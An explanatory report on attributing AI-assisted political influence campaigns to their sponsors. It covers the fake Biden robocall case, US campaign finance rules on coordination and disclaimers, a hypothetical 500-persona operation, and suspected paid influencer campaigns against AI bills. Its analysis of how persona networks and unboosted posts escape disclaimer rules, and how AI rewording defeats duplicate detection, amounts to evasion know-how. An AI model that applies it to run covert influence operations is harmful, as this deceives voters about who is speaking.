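# Tracing AI-generated political influence to its sponsors when unofficial accounts do the posting

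## Sponsors, operators and proxy accounts

A proxy account carries a sponsor's political message while appearing independent of that sponsor. The sponsor is the person or body that pays for or directs the message, whoever posts it. There is often also an operator, a firm, agency or team that runs the accounts for itself or for a client. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a post, and it can stop at any of these points. An investigator may identify the accounts but not who ran them, or identify the marketing firm that ran them but not who paid it.

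Parties, companies and governments used front groups and paid people to speak for them long before generative AI. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, argues that AI makes it cheaper to produce plausible text, to translate, and to invent people who comment and agree with one another.

### From post to sponsor

Tracing a post to its sponsor means connecting the post to an account, the account to an operator, and the operator to a sponsor. Each step requires different evidence, usually held by a different party.

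Tracing a post to an account is normally easy, since the platform shows the account's name beside the post and anyone can save a copy. When many accounts post the same text at once, it is harder to tell who started it. Telephone calls and leaflets are harder still to trace because they have no account in the ordinary sense, and a caller can forge the number the recipient sees.

The best evidence linking an account to its operator is in the platform's own logs. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) lists account creation dates, email addresses and exit IP addresses (the network addresses from which a user's traffic enters the internet) as examples. Outsiders cannot see this data. A platform that removes a network may name a culprit, but it does not hand over the technical data behind that judgement, as *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith,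 Pamment and colleagues, 2026) points out. Platforms also cut back researchers' access to more ordinary data in 2024 and 2025.

Outside investigators therefore work from what operators leave in public. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, searched for replacement websites. They compared registration dates, hosting addresses and the tracking codes that site owners use to count visitors, and classed a site as RT's only if at least two technical markers matched. Two sites that report their visitors to the same Google Analytics account very probably have the same people behind them. For social media accounts, investigators can compare wording and timing. If a dozen channels publish identical text within minutes, a single operator is probably behind them, though this is weaker evidence than a shared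 tracking code. Scala notes that generative AI can put one message into many different wordings, so a search for duplicates finds less, and that genuine mobilisation also produces posts that look alike.

Linking an operator to a sponsor requires evidence that the sponsor paid the operator or gave it orders. Smith and colleagues count financial evidence, such as payment records, advertising accounts and cryptocurrency transfers, among the clearest, because funding is harder to disguise than content. It is also the hardest to get. Banks and payment companies hold the records and release them only to courts, police and regulators with the power to demand them. Everyone else depends on leaks, employees who talk or contractors who kept screenshots. Without these, people fall back on asking who benefits, which is a poor guide because an attack on one candidate in a six-way race can benefit the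 other five.

A government suspected of sponsoring an operation may be involved to different degrees. Smith and colleagues use a scale that Healey devised for cyber-attacks, on which a state may only encourage an operation, help shape it, coordinate it or order it. If officials repeat a story in public, that is some evidence of encouragement, but showing that the state ordered the operation requires proof of command, which is seldom public.

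Investigators usually state how confident they are in a finding, using terms such as "likely" or "high confidence". The meaning of these terms varies between organisations. The British government's scale defines "highly likely" as 80–90% and "unlikely" as 25–35%, while other bodies grade confidence from low to high. Investigators can also assign different levels to different parts of one network, such as high for an official government account and low for the anonymous accounts that amplify it.

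### Three separate questions

People arguing about a suspicious campaign often confuse three questions: whether AI made the content, whether the accounts are coordinated, and who paid. In a hypothetical case, forty accounts complain about a planned tram line on the same afternoon, and a forensic firm finds that software generated the photographs in all forty posts. The accounts could still belong to forty residents who used the same popular image tool. If login records instead placed every account in one office, where staff typed each word by hand, the accounts would be coordinated without AI, but a bus company, a political party or nobody might have paid for the work. If a bank record instead showed that the bus company had paid one resident, who wrote her own post and had never heard of the other thirty-nine, the payer would be known but there would be no network.

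A positive result from an AI detector is weak evidence about sponsorship. Scala argues that analysts should ask whether posts, accounts and timing fit together as one process, rather than whether AI wrote the posts. Under Scala's scheme, officials can start responding to such a provisional grouping, with monitoring or a public clarification, before anyone knows the sponsor.

The question of who paid for political material also arises when nobody is concerned with how it was made. Just before the November 2026 US elections, New Hampshire's attorney general ordered firms to stop sending political mailers that lacked the legally required statement of who had paid. NHPR's *NH Attorney General orders firms to stop anonymous political mailers* (2026) reports that all three mailers either attacked the Republican Senate candidate John Sununu or promoted Edmond LaPlante of the Constitution Party.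 The state objected to the missing name, and would have had the same objection whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text.

### Kinds of proxy

| Proxy | Who speaks | Misleads about identity? | Misleads about payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer supporter | A real person who agrees with the message | No | No |
| Paid real person | A real person under their own name | No | Yes, unless they disclose the fee |
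| Invented persona | An operator behind a made-up name, face and biography | Yes | Yes, if a sponsor is paying |
| Front organisation | A body that a sponsor set up or controls | Yes, about who controls it | Usually |

Volunteers who post the exact wording a campaign sends them are still expressing their honest opinions. But to an outsider, a few hundred volunteers pasting the same paragraph can look very much like a network of fake accounts.

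The paid influencer may be sincere too, but the audience does not know about the fee. A one-word label would disclose it, though US campaign finance law often does not require one.

A persona expresses the opinions of a person who does not exist. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts work together while misleading people about who runs them. But a persona may have no one paying for it. An unpaid enthusiast who runs ten fake profiles deceives people only about identity.

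A front organisation can be legally real, with an office and staff, and still mislead. Smith and colleagues describe the Foundation for Combating Repression, which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, established in Russia. Investigators traced a fabricated story about Ukrainian authorities deporting children to Spain back to the foundation's website. The site's registration record lists the owner as "Private Person", which is odd for a charity but proves nothing on its own.

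### The New Hampshire calls

The best-documented American case used the stolen identities of real people, a disguise that the table does not quite cover. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to likely Democratic voters. A voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name. The former chair learned of the calls only when strangers began ringing back.

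The number on the screen thus pointed to a victim, but telephone companies record which company passed each call to them, and an industry body called the Industry Traceback Group can follow those records back one company at a time. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, sets out the whole path. Lingo Telecom, in Texas, was the first company to put many of the calls on the network. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. In response to a subpoena, Life identified Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership that sells recorded-message campaigns. Life also identified Voice Broadcasting's client, Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans.

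The public learned this gradually. On 6 February, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named Life and Walter Monk as the source. The state would not comment on whether anyone else had directed Life, and it could not yet confirm press reports that the voice was made with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Tracy's *AG Identifies Texas Firms Linked To AI Robocalls Purporting To Be Biden* reported that the state was still looking for the motive and the financial backers.

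Life's subpoena response is dated 7 February, so investigators probably had Kramer's name within a day or so of that announcement. Everyone else learned it from an insider. The Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake* recounts that Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News on 23 February that he had made the recording for Kramer, and that he shared text messages, call logs and payment records. The job took Carpenter under 20 minutes and cost $1, according to The Daily Beast's *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall*. Kramer's father paid him $150 through the payment app Venmo. Kramer admitted responsibility three days after the NBC story.

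The emails that the FCC obtained by subpoena show that Kramer ran the operation. He wrote the script, supplied the list of voters, set the time of the calls and chose the false number, which he had found in the write-in group's filings with the Federal Election Commission.

It is harder to say whether anyone was behind Kramer. He had been working for Dean Phillips, the congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, on getting Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. CKOM reported that Carpenter had thought the client was the Biden campaign. CNN's *Phillips campaign distances itself from consultant who allegedly commissioned fake Biden robocall* quotes a Phillips spokeswoman as saying that if Kramer was involved, he had acted "of his own volition". Kramer also said that the Phillips campaign had not known about the robocall, that he had acted for nobody else, and that he wanted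 to shock the authorities into regulating AI.

The FCC recorded this as Kramer's claim and cited only his interview with investigators and a podcast appearance in support. The sums are consistent with his acting alone. Reuters reported that Kramer said he had paid $500 to have the calls sent, on top of the $150. His conduct is harder to reconcile with a public-spirited demonstration. Carpenter said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails and had told him that nobody could trace the calls. Kramer's explanation, in Fortune (2024), was that he had meant to keep quiet only until after the South Carolina primary. He could have been protecting either a client or himself. The FCC's order contains no evidence of another payer, but it also cites no examination of Kramer's other income or clients that could rule one out. Kramer was most likely his own sponsor (moderate confidence), and he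 was almost certainly the operator.

None of the legal proceedings had to settle the point. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It took a base of $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and egregious, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. Lingo settled for $1 million. State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Kramer had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the state held the primary in defiance of the national party, which made it a meaningless straw poll.

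The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, and three people who had received the call also sued. In settling, Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged that their former client's call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League. Kramer never appeared in the case, and in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him of $7,500 for each voter and barred him from running such calls anywhere in the country.

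In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge explained that Kramer's acquittal did not bar the civil claims because they rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. One of those statutes requires recorded political messages in New Hampshire to state who is paying for them. Kramer violated it because the recording named no payer, and the court could find this without deciding who should have been named. No one tested that question in evidence either, because Kramer defaulted and so conceded the facts the plaintiffs alleged. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC.

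## Correct the Record and US campaign finance law

Investigators had to identify Steve Kramer from telephone records, but Correct the Record, a political committee that backed Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election, told reporters who it was, whom it supported and that it was working with her campaign. The dispute was over whether the millions it spent counted as contributions to Clinton, which federal law limited to $2,700 and required both giver and recipient to report.

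Supporters of a US candidate may spend as much as they like independently of the campaign. If they spend in cooperation with the candidate or at the candidate's request, the Federal Election Campaign Act treats the money as a contribution, on the reasoning that an advertisement the campaign helped plan is worth about as much to it as cash.

### The internet exemption

In *Internet Communications* (2006), the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-member agency that enforces the Act, applied the rules to paid internet advertisements but exempted unpaid posts. The commissioners wanted ordinary people to be able to write about elections without keeping financial records. For example, a volunteer who buys WiFi in a café and writes a blog post with a campaign's help does not have to report anything.

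Correct the Record, an organisation with paid staff, relied on the exemption. When it split from its parent committee in May 2015, it said it would buy no advertising and argued that it could therefore coordinate freely with Hillary Clinton's campaign. The appeals court opinion in *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* (Pillard, 2024) lists what the complaint says it did next. Thirty people in a "war room" defended Clinton during her October 2015 testimony on the Benghazi attack and put out 18 news releases in one morning. A polling firm ran a poll during a Democratic debate, and consultants booked Clinton's allies onto radio and television. In April 2016 the committee announced an online task force costing more than $1 million, which would hire former reporters, bloggers and designers to "go after Clinton critics".

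The task force is the part of Correct the Record that most resembles a proxy network, because a sponsor was paying people to argue its case on social media. Correct the Record read the law as exempting their salaries as well as their posts, no matter how closely they worked with the campaign.

### The complaint and the court ruling

In October 2016 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Correct the Record had spent up to $5.95 million in coordination with Clinton's campaign without disclosing the spending as coordinated. The committee had reported spending close to $10 million but had marked none of it as a contribution to Clinton, and her campaign had reported receiving none. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation. Much of the money had gone to salaries, travel, rent and computers, and the lawyers did not accept that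 the cost of a poll counted as the cost of an internet post because the committee published the poll online.

An investigation takes four votes, and only four of the six commissioners' seats were filled at the time. The commissioners split 2–2 along party lines. The two who voted no argued that if a post is exempt, so is everything spent to produce it, including consultants, travel and staff time. They also refused to make the committee divide its overheads between online and offline work, because they thought this requirement might chill political speech. For spending plainly unrelated to internet posts, such as training media allies, they wanted evidence that the campaign had coordinated each item.

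The Campaign Legal Center sued in August 2019. The FEC did not have the four votes it needed to defend itself, so Correct the Record and the Clinton campaign defended the dismissal instead. A district judge ruled in 2020 that the Center had no standing to sue. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2022, and later that year the district court decided the case in the Center's favour. The FEC then appeared in the case and appealed.

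On 9 July 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the district court. Judge Pillard wrote that the exemption cannot cover spending "only tangentially related" to an eventual post. Under the reasoning of the two commissioners who had blocked the investigation, a committee could exempt its entire rent by tweeting occasionally, and a campaign could get a free poll by having an outside group commission one and post the results on a blog. The court also considered it unreasonable to demand item-by-item proof of coordination when Correct the Record had told newspapers that the coordination rules did not apply to it.

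The ruling left the exemption in place. The Campaign Legal Center had not challenged it, and had apparently accepted that it covers some production costs, such as making a video for the web. The court told the FEC to determine which costs the exemption covers. It also gave the agency another 30 days to act, after which the group could pursue its own lawsuit against the committee and the campaign, which a district judge had put on hold in 2023. By then the spending was about eight years old. The time limit for civil penalties is five years, so the FEC probably could not have imposed a fine whatever it decided. Less than ten months later, the agency lost the quorum it needs to decide such matters.

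### The test for a coordinated communication

The costs the court discussed, such as rent and polling, fall under the Act's general rule on coordinated spending. eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* sets out a separate test for messages. A message is a coordinated communication, and therefore a contribution, only if it meets a payment standard, a content standard and a conduct standard.

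The payment standard is simple: someone other than the candidate or party pays at least part of the cost.

The content standard concerns the message. A broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement meets it by naming a candidate shortly before an election. Any other message must be a "public communication" that republishes the campaign's own material, plainly urges a vote for or against a named candidate ("express advocacy") or cannot reasonably be read any other way, or mentions a candidate close to an election. For House and Senate candidates, "close" means within 90 days of the vote, in the place where the candidate is running.

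Contact between the payer and the campaign meets the conduct standard if the campaign asked for the message or agreed to a suggestion, had a material say in its content, audience or timing, or discussed the campaign's plans with the payer in a way that shaped the message. The FEC's *Coordinated communications*, a plain-language guide, adds that the two sides need not have reached any agreement. The provision on common vendors matters for marketing firms. If a firm advised the candidate in the previous 120 days and then uses what it learned to produce an outside group's messages, the group has made a contribution, although the candidate does not count as having received one. A written firewall between the firm's two teams protects the group unless information passes between them anyway.

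Most of this therefore depends on the phrase "public communication". eCFR's *Public communication* covers newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and other general political advertising. It excludes anything on the internet unless someone paid to place or promote it on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. A free post therefore fails the content standard even if the candidate dictated every word. Kramer's thousands of calls probably amounted to a telephone bank, and so to a public communication, but posting the same recording on Facebook for free would not have been one.

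### Paying a platform and paying an influencer

The disclaimer rules also use the phrase "public communication". In campaign finance law, a disclaimer is a statement on a message of who paid for it. According to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022), political committees must put one on all their public communications, and everyone else must do so when a public communication contains express advocacy or asks for contributions. If no candidate authorised the message, the disclaimer must say so and give the payer's full name and an address, telephone number or website. According to eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, committees must also put disclaimers on their own websites, apps and bulk emails.

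An early version of the 2022 rule covered messages "placed or promoted" for a fee. After a backlash, the FEC removed the words "or promoted", and Axios' *FEC scales back digital ad transparency rule after backlash* (2022) pointed out that the rule would no longer cover payments to social media users for promotion. The FEC restored the words in *Technological Modernization* (2024) but defined them narrowly. A message is "promoted for a fee" when someone pays the website, app or platform to increase its circulation, prominence or availability there.

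According to the FEC's examples, if a political committee posts a fundraising video for free and then pays the platform to boost it, the video is a public communication and needs a disclaimer. If the committee instead pays a person to post the same video to that person's followers, it is not a public communication, even if the committee also pays the person to make the video.

It reasoned that paying a platform is like buying airtime, because the platform owns the medium and distributes the message for the buyer. Without the change, an advertiser could have posted for free, then paid to promote the post and argued that it needed no disclaimer. On this view, an influencer, by contrast, is an individual choosing what to tell followers who have sought out their posts.

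The comparison with airtime is sound, but the account of influencers is less convincing. Social media feeds routinely show posts to people who never followed the author, and someone who follows an account for make-up tips has not sought out a Senate campaign's message. It is also odd that a committee must name itself when it spends $50 to boost a post but not when it pays an influencer $15,000.

### A worked example: 500 AI personas

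A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums because it spends independently of candidates. Suppose one pays a marketing firm $200,000 to run 500 AI personas during the last two months of a US Senate race. The personas post for free and urge people to vote for one candidate. The table gives the likely results as the facts change one at a time.

| Facts | Report to the FEC | Disclaimer on the posts | Contribution to the candidate |
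|---|---|---|---|
| The super PAC acts alone | Yes, naming the firm and the candidate | No | No |
| The campaign arranged it | Yes, but perhaps without naming the candidate | No | Disputed; probably not for writing and posting |
| A dark-money group pays, acting alone | Yes, but often without the money's original source | No | No |
| The super PAC pays a platform to boost some posts | Yes, including the boosting | Yes, on the boosted posts | Only if the campaign was involved |
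| A foreign national pays | Reporting does not make it legal | A disclaimer does not make it legal | Illegal with or without the campaign's involvement |

**The super PAC acts alone.** The $200,000 is an independent expenditure, which has no limit, because the posts urge a vote and the campaign had no part in them. The super PAC must report the date, amount and purpose of the payment, the firm it paid and the candidate it supported. For a payment this large, it must also file a separate report within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the final 20 days before the election. Anyone can read these reports on the FEC's website.

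The reports would not identify the accounts. The contract works out at $400 a persona, and if the super PAC had paid 500 real people that much each, it would have had to name them all, because committees itemise payments above $200. A payment to one firm needs only one line, with a stated purpose that might be "digital consulting". A reporter who had found the 500 accounts could not match them to that line without evidence from the firm or the platform.

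The posts probably need no disclaimer, since nobody paid a platform for them. A complainant could argue that the FEC's reasoning does not fit, because the agency exempted individuals who decide what to share with their own audiences, and no such individuals exist here. A firm that sells space on 500 accounts looks much like an advertising platform. But the definition of promotion depends on whether someone paid to increase a message's reach on a platform, and the FEC's explanation also exempts people who pay only to create a message. The exemption would most likely cover the personas too, unless the commissioners decided to treat invented people differently. The Act's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation does not help much either, because it concerns people who pretend to speak for a candidate or party, which a made-up retired nurse from Ohio does not do.

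**If the campaign arranged it,** the payment and conduct standards are met, but the content standard still is not, because free posts are not public communications. The 500 personas are therefore not a coordinated communication. The remaining question, as in the Correct the Record case, is whether the cost of producing them is a contribution under the general rule on coordinated spending.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers the fee for writing and posting. The fee is a good candidate because it pays directly for the post. But the FEC said in 2006 that when a committee pays people to engage in political activity online, their pay is still the committee's expenditure. An earlier ruling by the same court held that the agency may not exclude a communication if it involves an expenditure and the payer coordinated it with a candidate. If the firm also polled voters or bought data to choose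 the personas' targets, and the campaign got the results, the 2024 ruling makes it much harder to call those costs exempt. If any of the money counts as a contribution, it is illegal, because super PACs may not contribute to candidates.

Coordination can also make the public record less informative. An independent expenditure report has to name the candidate. Spending coordinated with a campaign is no longer independent, so if it also isn't treated as a contribution, a committee can report it as an ordinary payment to a vendor without naming the candidate, as Correct the Record did.

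The payer could also be the candidate's own party. Parties have long been able to spend more in coordination with their candidates than other groups can, up to a separate limit, which in most House races was $61,800 in 2024. The National Republican Senatorial Committee and others asked the Supreme Court to strike down this limit as a restriction on speech, and in 2026 the Court lifted the limits on party spending (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). A party could now plan the persona campaign with its candidate and pay to boost every post without being subject to that cap. Because the case concerned only limits, the party would still have to report the payments and put disclaimers on the boosted posts.

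**A dark-money group pays.** A dark-money group, typically a nonprofit that is not a political committee, can spend on politics without naming most of its donors. It still has to report an independent expenditure of this size, so its own name is public. The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, requires the amount, date and purpose, the candidate, and a certification under penalty of perjury as to whether the group coordinated with a campaign. In August 2018 a federal court struck down a rule that had let such groups withhold the names of nearly all their donors, and the FEC has since told them to name people who gave more than $200 for political purposes. Someone who gives to the group's general funds can still go unnamed.

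Disclosure here depends more on what the posts say than on who pays for them. If the personas praise the candidate's record on veterans without urging a vote, the posts are probably not express advocacy. The super PAC would still have to report the payment, because political committees report all their spending, but the nonprofit would have nothing to report to the FEC.

**Someone boosts the posts.** Suppose the super PAC spends a further $10,000 on boosting 20 of the posts. Those 20 become public communications and need disclaimers, but the other posts do not. A disclaimer saying that a super PAC paid for the post would undermine the persona, so a sponsor who wants secrecy has good reason not to boost. The sponsor can instead increase a post's circulation by having the 500 personas like, share and reply to one another. That avoids the disclaimer requirement because the platform receives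 no fee, and the definition of a public communication covers only payments to a platform or similar outlet.

If the campaign arranged the boosted posts, they meet all three standards and count as a contribution. This is the clearest violation in the example apart from the foreign one, and it depends on the relatively small sum paid to the platform.

Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence any federal, state or local election, directly or through someone else, and bars Americans from knowingly giving them substantial help. Permanent residents are exempt. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban but read it as covering express advocacy and not the discussion of issues. The Supreme Court later affirmed the decision. A foreign company that paid for personas to complain about tariffs, without mentioning a vote, would probably fall outside the ban.

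The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 disclosure law, might still apply. It covers people who do political activities or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal, which can be a government, party, company or individual. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days, file their contracts and payments, and label the material they distribute with the client's name. An American firm running the tariff personas would have to do all this unless one of the Act's exemptions applied, such as the one for registered lobbyists of some private clients.

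In September 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with conspiring to violate the Act and to launder money. The indictment alleged that they had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which hired well-known American commentators to make videos. In February 2025, however, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and to rely otherwise on civil enforcement. The Act is difficult to apply at all if the firm is also abroad. Prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind many fake American accounts in 2016, with conspiracy to defraud the United States rather than with violating the Act.

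### The petition on influencers

Campaigns have used the influencer exemption heavily. The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) gives examples. In 2022 John Fetterman's Senate campaign in Pennsylvania paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi to make a video mocking his opponent, Mehmet Oz, for moving from New Jersey. The video did not mention the payment. In 2024 Priorities USA, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, reportedly spent $1 million on influencers, expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 a post, and let them decide whether to disclose. In 2025 a nonprofit called Chorus reportedly offered Democratic influencers up to $8,000 a month under contracts that forbade them to reveal the arrangement.

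The petition, filed in October 2025, asks the FEC to require a disclaimer whenever someone pays an influencer to create or promote political content. It disputes the 2006 argument that readers could find such payments in campaigns' reports. Campaigns usually pay an agency, and only the agency appears in the reports. The Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million for "digital consulting" to Village Marketing Agency, whose site does not appear to list the influencers it hires. Even a complete list would not help someone watching the video, who would have to wait for the report and then search it. These points seem right, and they apply even more strongly to personas, whose names would be useless in a report.

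The petition might not cover the 500 personas, though, because it defines influencers as "individuals" with a significant number of followers. An AI persona is not an individual, and an operator with 500 accounts doesn't need any one of them to be popular. A rule based on the payment, regardless of who or what did the posting, would avoid both problems.

One argument against wider disclosure is that it burdens small speakers. When the 2022 rule was in draft, the former FEC chairman Brad Smith, who founded the Institute for Free Speech, objected that people who cannot afford lawyers would have to follow rules they could not understand. Commenters on the later rule also feared that it would chill ordinary citizens' speech. In 2006 the FEC agreed with a commenter that it was unfair to require disclosure from bloggers when the law did not require it from other people whom campaigns pay. There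 is also a constitutional argument based on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court reasoned that people may have good grounds, such as fear of retaliation, for not signing their views.

The opposing precedent is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Court allowed corporations to spend on elections but upheld disclaimer requirements by eight votes to one. The question is whether a paid influencer is more like the woman with the leaflets or a television station. The free-speech objection has some weight for a student who accepts $100 to post about a candidate she already likes, though exempting small payments or requiring only a one-word label would address most of it. It has little weight for a firm operating 500 invented people, because the personas have no views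 of their own to suppress and the sponsor would lose only the anonymity of a large advertising buyer, which the Court has not protected.

### State rules

Some states already require what the petition asks for. In 2023 the Texas Tribune reported that the company Influenceable had recruited young influencers to defend the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, during his impeachment. The next year the Texas Ethics Commission adopted a rule requiring people who are paid to post political advertising to disclose the payment.

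Under California's law, in force since January 2024, anyone a committee pays to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure online must disclose the payment in the post, and the committee must tell them about this duty. An older California regulation also addresses the agency problem by making committees that pay for favourable online content report who provided it and where it first appeared, unless the content itself discloses the payment. In the example, that report could connect the firm's $200,000 to particular accounts if the committee filled in the form honestly.

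Neither state's rules would apply to the Senate race in the example, because federal law generally displaces state rules on the financing of federal campaigns. The state rules cover elections for governor, the legislature and local office, and California's also cover ballot measures.

### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC could not have acted on any of this from the start of May 2025, because it had fewer than the four members it needs. In early 2025 President Trump fired the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub, and two Republicans resigned, which left three members. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, left that autumn to run for Congress, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2025) counts four vacancies in the year, one of them disputed.

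With two members, the FEC still published campaign finance reports, so the super PAC's $200,000 would have appeared on its website. But throughout the general election campaign, it could not act on the influencer petition or open an investigation, which is how it would get the firm's contract and list of accounts. CBS News reported in October 2026 that two congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, had written to the agency in July to ask for its help on artificial intelligence.

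Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026). The Senate Rules Committee did not advance them until 1 December, on a party-line vote, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominees that included them, and confirmation looked likely that morning, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). Before the vote, the reform group Issue One welcomed the confirmations in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026).

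Stow and Woodson would face a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. With them, the FEC would have two Democrats and two Republicans, so every investigation would need all four votes. The Correct the Record complaint failed before a commission with the same numbers.

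## Paid influencers and an AI-written news site in the US debate over AI policy

Federal election law has few rules for sponsors who try to influence a bill rather than an election. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the US government to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and few people noticed. On 15 January 2026, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, conservative accounts on X began attacking the bill.

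Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* quotes 13 posts from 12 accounts. The first two posts were six minutes apart, and the last came about 27 hours later. The accounts included those of Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, and Laura Loomer, an activist with 1.8 million followers. Most of the posts said the bill would take power from Trump and give it to Congress. Several blamed Democrats, although all of the bill's sponsors were Republicans. Two posts misspelled "AI" the same way, with a lower-case L in place of the capital I.

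### What the shared wording shows

Model Republic counted recurring phrases and found that eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race and four mentioned Trump's authority as commander in chief. These counts are weak evidence, because any supporter of Trump's trade policy might use such stock phrases. The spelling error is much better evidence, because hardly anyone would type it. Someone pasting the text would probably miss it, since the two letters look alike in many typefaces. The mistake tends to appear when software reads text from an image or a scanned page.

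The commentator Joey Mannarino spelled "AI" correctly in his first sentence and wrongly after it, as if he had added a line of his own to pasted text. The other post with the error came three hours later from an anonymous account called Not Jerome Powell. That post also shares the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners" with a post by the activist Ryan Fournier. It shares a line about people lying to House Republicans with Parscale's post. All four could have taken different sentences from a common document. But Not Jerome Powell posted last, so whoever runs the account could have copied from the other three.

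Some of the posts almost certainly had a common source, but the wording does not show who that source was or whether anyone was paid. Lobbyists, party staff and campaign groups routinely send talking points to sympathisers, and Model Republic accepts that this may be what happened.

Its reason for suspecting payment is the accounts' history. Six of the 12 had documented or apparent ties to campaigns by Influenceable, the firm that recruited young people to defend Ken Paxton in Texas. In March 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that Influenceable had offered $1,000 or more for each post criticising a plan to stop people buying soda with food aid. Two of the six, Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's, had labelled earlier posts about a film as paid partnerships, so either nobody paid them for the January posts or they disclose payment for films but not for politics.

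Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts. Model Republic contacted Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders it could reach, but none replied. It had asked on a Friday night and published the next day. Mast accused Nvidia of using "paid minions" and pointed to the shared error, but he was drawing on the same posts as everyone else, so his accusation is not independent evidence. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), a news service with a conservative readership, reported the accusation but noted that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign.

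Nvidia had a motive, because it stood to lose billions of dollars, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had publicly opposed the bill. But the White House had a motive too, because it wanted to keep control of chip exports. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, reposted Wall Street Mav's attack with the word "Correct".

In February five conservative accounts, including Fournier's, published seven posts against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. The posts stopped the night before a committee approved the bill 24–1. Tyler Johnston, who runs Model Republic's parent organisation, described them in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* (2026). He notes that these posts also spanned 27 hours, but that figure depends on which posts he found, so it is weak evidence of coordination. He had also learned that Gentry Gevers, one of the January posters, was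 a recruiter for Influenceable. He called this "still not a smoking gun", because the same people may work for other firms or join in without pay.

The Florida posts contain no shared typing error. They make the same few points (Trump's agenda, lost jobs, higher costs) in different words, as they would if a language model had reworded one message. *PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that sells detection services, describes at least 400 accounts on X that used language models this way. Johnston does not say that anyone did so in Florida, and people can paraphrase too. But an operator who had read the January article would know not to paste the same text across accounts.

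### The Midas Project as a source

Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises and accept more public scrutiny. Nearly all the original evidence in these cases comes from the nonprofit, which opposes many of the people it investigates. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed both The Midas Project and Encode, an AI policy group, during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Johnston has also written that an anonymous account from the political network he was investigating had targeted him personally. The Midas Project said it took no position on the chip bill.

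A reader of one of Johnston's articles complained that Model Republic's "About" page did not name an author, and suggested that Johnston disclose his funding sources. The request is reasonable because the publication writes about hidden sponsors.

The Midas Project's interest affects some of its findings more than others. Anyone can check where a link leads or read a website's code in a browser, and Model Republic published the data behind its largest investigation. Its conclusions about who was paying involve more judgement, and its staff had reasons to suspect the AI industry before they began.

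### Urban Legend's tracking links

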